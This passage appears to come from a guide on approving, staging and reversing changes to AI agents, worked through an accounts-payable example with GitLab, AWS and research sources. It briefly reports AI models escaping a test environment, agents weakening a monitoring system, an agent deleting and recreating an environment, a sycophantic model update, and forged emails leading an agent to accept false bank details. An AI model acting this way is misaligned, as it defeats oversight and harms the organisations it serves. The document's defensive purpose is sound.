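Approving a range of edits in advance suits frequent small changes. The platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) uses records of agents' past work to improve them automatically. Edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live without a person's approval, because the platform can restore the old text. It makes no decision if nobody has measured the strength of the automatic check or if the old version is gone, and it records which condition was not met so that a person can take over. This third outcome is worth copying, because most automated tests report only a pass or a fail.

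This kind of rule treats an edit as reversible if someone can restore the old text, but restoring the text would not recover a payment made while the sentence about contacting staff was in force. An automatic check that counted completed invoices would probably score the new prompt higher. Defining the range by behaviour is safer. The department could approve in advance any edit to abbreviations, layout or greetings that no monitor or clerk relies on, and exclude any edit that affects when the agent asks, stops, refuses or warns.

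Safeguards that don't depend on the model save the most re-analysis, because they need less testing each time the model changes. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend enforcing security controls whether or not the model complies. For higher-risk agents, these include minimal permissions, restricted network access, separate credentials, time limits and a way to stop a run. They also warn that such controls can fail, citing the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. A new model therefore still needs safeguard tests, though they can be brief.

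These controls also don't check whether an invoice is genuine. If the agent drafts a payment to a false account and the clerk approves it, the payment tool will find a valid approval and send the money. The department can build part of that check into the payment tool, which could refuse any account number that differs from the one on file until a second person has telephoned the supplier. Then neither the cheaper model nor the sentence about contacting staff could weaken the check, and the main remaining way to redirect a payment would be to tamper with the supplier records. The drawback is that someone would have to telephone the supplier for every genuine change of bank.

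Fixed rules can also outlive their purpose. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* quotes a developer who says that fallbacks built for a weaker model "turned into shackles" when a stronger one arrived, and it advises teams to separate lasting parts of the harness from those that only compensate for a model's weaknesses. The two can be hard to tell apart. A rule that returns unmatched invoices to the clerk may have begun as a workaround for a model that guessed badly, but it also blocks invented suppliers. Before removing the rule because it slows down a better model, a team should ask the same five questions as for any other change.

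## Approving, releasing and reversing a change

After the finance department has analysed a change to its accounts-payable agent, somebody still has to decide whether to release it. The analysis may have missed something, so it makes sense to try the change on a few invoices first and prepare a way to reverse it. Reversing the change is only a partial remedy, because restoring the old model doesn't recover payments the agent has already made.

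### The request and the approver

The proposer should request the change in writing. For the cheaper model, the request would give the exact configuration, the reason for the change, the screening answers, the test results and the steps for reversing it. It should also list the alternatives. Mundy says chemical plants often choose a solution before studying the problem and all the options, and then have to live with a poor choice or start again. If the department only wants to save money, lowering the current model's reasoning effort on simple invoices might save enough and would need less re-analysis.

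Someone other than the proposer should approve the change. Mundy recommends that the people who assess the risk be independent of the proposer, and that the approving manager's seniority match the risk that remains. The head of accounts payable benefits from the saving, so the company's financial controller could decide instead, with advice from someone who knows about fraud. The controller doesn't need to understand language models, but should be able to explain why the score on changed bank details is good enough.

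### GitLab's migration process

GitLab makes software for developers and runs its AI features on other companies' models. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how it moves a feature to a new model:

1. A central AI team opens a written record that lists the affected features, the changes in behaviour and any incompatibilities.
2. The same team adds the new model's configuration and checks that GitLab's systems support it.
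3. The team that owns each feature adjusts its prompts, runs evaluations and puts the model behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users.
4. The feature team turns the flag on for a small percentage of users and raises the percentage while it monitors performance. If problems arise, it turns the flag off.
5. Once the model is stable, the team removes the flag and updates the documentation.

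GitLab allows one to two weeks to move to a newer model version from the same supplier, and one to two months to move to a new supplier or a major version. When a supplier is retiring a model, GitLab aims to finish the move at least two to four weeks before the cutoff. A finance department that followed this rule would have 32 to 46 days to move if it received 60 days' notice.

A table in the document lists eight tasks and, for each one, makes the same team both responsible and accountable. The feature team evaluates the model, plans the rollout and handles any incidents. Product managers have a say only in the rollout plan and the documentation, and no task is called approval. Code review elsewhere in GitLab may provide some independent scrutiny, but a company that copies this process should add an approver. It should also keep the flag for longer, because the flag is the quick way to reverse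 the change.

For code completion, GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* requires all staff to try a new model before customers get it. GitLab may let customers opt out if they can't switch in time.

GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Duo Workflow Rollout Plan*, for example, covers moving a coding agent from Claude 3.7 to the new model. The new model had to score at least as well as the old one on 200 programming tasks, leave no more of them without a solution, and get favourable impressions from staff over a week. Individual employees had it from 23 May 2025, and the plan scheduled its release to all staff for 5 June and to outside testers for 10 June. The team would pause or reverse the rollout if requests weren't reaching the new model, responses slowed, or users accepted less of its work.

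A worse model can meet the score requirement by chance. If the old model solves 60% of such tasks and the new one 55%, the new one will still match or beat the old one on 200 tasks about one time in six, assuming the runs are independent. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release* sets conditions that are easier to check. Before the feature moves to the next stage, it must run for two consecutive weeks without a serious incident, and at least 95% of the files it generates must be valid.

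### Amazon's guidance for agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bases approval on risk. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated checks only |
| 2 | New tools, restructured prompts, model settings | Automated checks and a colleague's review |
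| 3 | More autonomy, new categories of tool, new models, changed guardrails | Automated checks, a technical lead and a business owner |

Automated checks run before human review, so that reviewers don't spend time on a change that has already failed. If an approver doesn't respond, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. Tier 1 changes have no human approver, so only the suggestion to use a backup approver makes sense under these tiers.

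Tier 1 covers only edits that can't materially alter behaviour, but these are hard to identify. The eleven-word sentence about contacting staff, for example, would look like a minor wording change. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists treating prompt changes as low-risk among common mistakes. A department that uses these tiers should therefore answer the screening questions before it assigns a tier.

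AWS recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version and expanding only when quality measures are good. Rollback should take less than five minutes and return to a baseline that the team has explicitly marked as good. The previous version may be a poor choice because it might have been released only an hour earlier. AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter.

AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* describes five levels of maturity, from prompts embedded in code with no version history to automatic rollback. The third level, which includes automated evaluation before release and tested rollback instructions, is probably enough for an agent that handles a hundred invoices a day.

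GitLab's documents describe its internal practice, and AWS's pages are recommendations from a company that sells many of the services they mention. Neither includes figures on how many faulty changes these steps stopped or let through. Experience elsewhere is mixed. Anthropic added a waiting period and gradual releases only after its problems with Claude Code. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed a trial with a small group of users and then reached everyone. The main reason to stage a release is that a fault affects fewer people while somebody looks for it.

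### From approval to closure

Just before release, somebody should confirm that the tested configuration is the one going live. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends labelling every part of a release with the ID of its test run. The finance department can compare the live model version, settings, assembled prompt, tools, permissions and monitors with the record of that run. It should then follow one harmless invoice through the live system, because a test payment tool may have different permissions from the real one.

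A small first stage limits the damage but provides little evidence about rare hazards. Suppose the department receives 100 invoices a day and one in 200 has changed bank details. If the new model handles 10% of invoices, it will receive one with changed details about once every 20 working days, and a five-day stage has a nearly four in five chance of including none. The department should therefore add test invoices with changed bank details during each stage. It should also keep each supplier on one model and label every memory note with the version that wrote it. Otherwise, the two models will use each other's notes.

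The department has to set the stop conditions before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures*, for example, calls for a response within 5 minutes if errors rise to more than twice the baseline, but allows 4 to 6 hours if evaluation scores fall by more than 5%. A decline in quality can therefore last for hours even if the rollback itself takes five minutes. For the accounts-payable agent, the release should stop if a single change of account number goes unflagged or if the agent produces more drafts per hour than the clerk can check. The clerk should also be able to stop it without asking anyone.

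The change closes when somebody has updated the configuration record, the hazard list and the staff instructions. The new version should replace the old baseline only after it has worked well for long enough.

### What rollback leaves behind

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from what it has done to the world. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of the agent's actions.

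Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside changes | Looking up a supplier |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a draft still in the queue |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a supplier record that staff can block |
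| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | A wrong payment that the bank may recall |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Revealing one supplier's bank details to another |

An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Classifying actions this way is hard. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the pair's own draft list.

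In one set of experiments, technically perfect restorations still destroyed work. After an agent and then a colleague edited a text file, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the merging program left the decision to a person. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The files and databases were small and artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

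Attempts to compensate for an action can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recovering anything already sent outside depends on the provider that received it. It also warns that an agent restored to a saved state may repeat its earlier actions unless a record shows which ones it has taken. An agent that pays bills, for example, could draft the same payments twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it, so that people who find a bad record can trace everything that followed from it.

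After a rollback, the old model can pick up the new model's habits from memory. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through shopping, travel and search tasks. While shopping, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned verification more often than the smaller one when each had its own history, but almost as rarely once it inherited the smaller model's history. In all 16 comparisons where two models alternated repeatedly, scores were better when the stronger model received a summary of the weaker model's sessions instead of the full history. These results are a good reason to review what a withdrawn model wrote before its replacement reads it, although they did not come from safety tests and summaries can drop rules.

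Switching back to the old model also creates a combination nobody has tested, because the old model now runs with new notes. Kang and colleagues advise running an agent's stored state on the target model under realistic pressure before switching, and the same advice applies to switching back.

### Reversing the model swap after a week

Suppose the cheaper model passed its early stages and has handled all 500 invoices for a week. On Friday a supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. The clerk finds that the agent took a new account number from a forged email and didn't flag it.

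The clerk stops new drafts and asks the bank to hold any approved payments it hasn't sent. The developer copies the logs and the memory, checks that the supplier still offers the old model version, and restores it together with the prompt, settings and monitor that it used. Before it handles live mail, it processes the stored probe invoices. All this might take an hour, but dealing with what the new model left behind takes longer:

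| Left by the new model | Number | What the department does |
|---|---|---|
| Payments sent | 450 | Compares account numbers with the supplier records, telephones where they differ, and asks the bank to recall false payments |
| Drafts waiting | 50 | Withdraws them and has the old model draft them again |
| New supplier records | 6 | Blocks them until someone confirms each supplier |
| Memory notes | 80 | Sets them aside and checks them against the original emails |

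A program can compare 450 account numbers in seconds. At the usual rate, two or three will differ. One of those is the fraud, and the bank may not recover the money.

Two shortcuts would make things worse. Restoring last Friday's supplier database would erase every correction staff have made since. Running the old model on the whole week's mailbox would create new drafts for 450 invoices the company has already paid, so the department needs a list of those invoices first. Setting aside the memory can also remove instructions that the old model needs. If the clerk told the agent on Wednesday to hold all payments to one supplier, that instruction is among the 80 notes, and somebody has to put it back before the old model starts work.

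The supplier may also have retired the old version during the week. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends planning either to return to a known good state or to repair the fault in the live system. The original request should specify which, and give the last date on which a return is possible.

### Temporary and emergency changes

Flixborough's bypass pipe was meant to be temporary. Mundy recommends tracking the due date of every temporary change, so that one assessed only for short-term use doesn't become permanent. Temporary changes to agents also get left in place. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* mentions guardrail settings that somebody changed during an incident and experimental overrides that nobody reverted.

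Software can enforce the end date of a temporary change better than an industrial plant can. If the department raises the agent's run limit to clear a backlog at the end of a quarter, the harness can restore the old limit on Friday night. But a change should expire automatically only when the old setting is safer. A filter added to stop an attack should stay in place after its end date until somebody has reviewed it.

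For emergencies, some plants use a simplified process, then do a fuller assessment at the first opportunity. According to Mundy, the simplified process must keep the core of the normal one, and someone competent to decide must be available whenever the plant is running. The department's version could require one approver on call, the five screening questions, the probe invoices and a dated record, with a full review within five working days. If nobody completes the review in that time, the agent would lose the permission that the change affects.

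Reviewing a fix for longer makes it less likely to introduce a new fault, but leaves the known fault in place in the meantime. Suppose attackers have found wording that makes the agent accept false account numbers, and the model's supplier offers a patched version. Each day without the patch costs an expected $500. The patch has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that costs $40,000. One day of tests would reduce that chance to 2.5%, and ten days to 0.5%.

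| Release | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of a new fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| After one day | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| After ten days | $5,000 | $200 | $5,200 |

With these invented numbers, a one-day review is best. If the attack cost $5,000 a day, immediate release would be best. The department will have to guess the real figures, but even with rough guesses it would see that ten days is too long here. It can often reduce the cost of waiting by restricting the agent first. For example, clerks could draft payments by hand for a day while the tests run.

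### Changes written by agents

Coding agents now write many software changes, including edits to other agents' harnesses. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that internal users of Amazon's coding agents had triggered at least two outages, one of them after the agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon acknowledged only one outage, in one service in one region, and blamed misconfigured access, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

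In March, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays another Financial Times report. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that only some of the incidents that prompted the rule involved AI tools, and that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. Approval is useful only if the senior engineers have time to read the changes. In a survey by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, only 48% of 1,100 developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

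When an agent writes a change, the person who gave it the task should count as the proposer and so shouldn't approve the result. The approver should read the change itself and the test results, because the agent's summary may leave something out.

Edits to safeguards need a stricter rule. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during coding work, as Ghaffary reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026). An agent may suggest edits to monitors, permission limits, tests or the release process, but its account should have no permission to make them. A prompt that tells the agent to leave these alone is not enough, because an agent may come to see the monitor as an obstacle to its task.

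AWS suggests that a technical lead and a business owner approve changes to guardrails, but both may want the agent to work faster. At least one approver should be responsible for preventing losses and have no stake in the agent's output. In the finance department, the fraud specialist could fill that role, with the controller as the second approver. Either could tighten a limit alone in an emergency, but loosening one would always require both to approve.

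An edit can loosen a control however it is labelled. For example, an agent that tidies the wording of notes could remove the phrase the monitor searches for, and the monitor would stop working even though its code hadn't changed. The department should therefore send altered account numbers through the live system after every release and check that the alert still reaches the clerk.

### Measuring the process

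Mundy suggests that managers watch how many temporary changes are in place, how many are past their due date, and how many permanent changes remain open six months after implementation. Six months is too long for an agent, whose model may be close to retirement by then, so a month would be more suitable. AWS adds the total number of changes. The department could use these measures:

| Measure | What a high number may mean | How it can mislead |
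|---|---|---|
| Temporary changes past their end date | Stopgaps are becoming permanent | Staff may keep extending the dates |
| Emergency changes without a full review | The fast route has become the normal one | A quick signature may count as a review |
| Changes still open after a month | Records no longer match the agent | Staff may close entries without updating anything |
| Live changes with no request | People are bypassing the process | It misses changes that nobody logs |
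| Regressions that users found first | Tests and stop conditions miss what matters | It falls if users stop complaining |

The last measure is probably the most informative, because it counts failures of the whole process. The department should record who noticed each regression, how long it had been live, and whether any test could have found it.

None of these numbers shows whether approvers think about what they approve, but unfinished forms can reveal some neglect. In the public copies of three GitLab plans, *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Root Cause Analysis Rollout Plan*, *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Merge Commit Message Generation Rollout Plan* and *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Explain Vulnerability Rollout Plan*, the space for success criteria still holds the template's instruction to add some. GitLab intended to share its metrics in confidential comments, so the teams may have set criteria there. If they didn't,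 they had no agreed standard for judging whether the rollouts succeeded.

If approvers refuse no requests for a year, the proposals may all have been good, or the approvers may not have been paying attention. The department can test this by occasionally submitting a flawed request, just as it plants false invoices to test the clerk. For example, the request might show a higher total score but include a table further down with a lower score on cases with changed bank details. An approver who signs it needs more time, better information or fewer requests.
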